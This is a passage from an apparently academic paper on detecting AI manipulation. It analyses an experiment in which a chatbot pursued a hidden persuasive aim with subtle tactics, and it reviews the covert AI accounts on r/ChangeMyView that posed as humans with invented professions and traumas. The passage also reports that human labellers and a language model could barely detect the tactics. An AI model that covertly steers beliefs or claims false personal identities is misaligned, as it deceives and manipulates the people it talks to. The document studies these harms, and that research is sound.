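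Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. The estimated reduction, adjusted for differences between topics, was 12 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 16). Both groups became more confident in their opinions by about the same amount.

These disclosures came from the chatbot's own plans, not from a detector. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named its tactic and aim, and the interface displayed the plan's contents. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly more than chance would predict. The experiment therefore shows what accurate disclosure can do, but also that nobody in the study could have produced such disclosures without access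 to the plan.

The study had no group that received warnings about a chatbot that was not manipulative. We therefore cannot tell how much the labels helped people recognise manipulation, rather than making them distrust anything with a label. The difference matters if most alarms are false, as they would be with any of the judges in the table at a prevalence of 1%.

Most participants did not confront the chatbot after the warning. The researchers sorted 1,927 messages from people who received the disclosures. In 40% they carried on the conversation, in 28% they argued with the content of the advice, and in fewer than 5% they challenged the chatbot's motives. People who more often carried on without resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but those who resisted may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

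An early version of the chatbot was so heavy-handed that people saw through it without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. One person who tried the early version described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". If that feeling counts as knowledge of the influence, only the method was still hidden, and the labels identified it.

At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim. People who had used the ordinary chat window then thought less of the advice than before, but the researchers did not ask them to rate the original statement again, so we do not know whether finding out afterwards reversed the change in their beliefs. The experiment does show that finding out during the conversation limits that change.

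Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Users found out only in April 2025, after the experiment had ended. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the accounts' 1,532 comments, using a language model to label them.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. A language model has no career or childhood, so a claim of this kind is false whatever we think about machine belief. An inspector can therefore tell that the claim is false without knowing what the model believes, but only if she knows that a model wrote the comment. The comments also differed in style from those of human users. They cited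 outside sources far more often and almost always contradicted the other person. However, Jaidka and Ahmed took their figures for human users from earlier studies rather than the same discussions, and a difference in style could at best show that a machine wrote a comment, not that its author was dishonest.

Every reply on this forum is meant to change the poster's mind, so the accounts' intention to persuade was no secret. They concealed that their author was a machine. KBE is poorly suited to this case because it gives each agent only one name, so it cannot easily describe a user who knows that an account is trying to persuade him but not that the account is a machine. The comments also don't show what the users suspected. The only evidence of their beliefs is a mark that users award when a reply has changed their view, and reports at the time credited each account with between 6 and 12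 of these marks.

To compare the concealment theorem with real users, researchers would have to ask them what they think the system knows or believes. Neither *The Hidden Puppet Master* nor *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did so. The second came closest, asking participants what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve and how sincere and capable it seemed. The sincerity and capability ratings resemble the two halves of Liau's cautious trust. Participants who saw the disclosures gave lower ratings on both, with a larger difference for sincerity. But a low sincerity rating does not show whether a participant thinks the chatbot *knows* that its advice is wrong. According to the theorem, someone with consistent beliefs who accepts the advice cannot think the chatbot knows it is wrong, though she may well think the chatbot disbelieves it.
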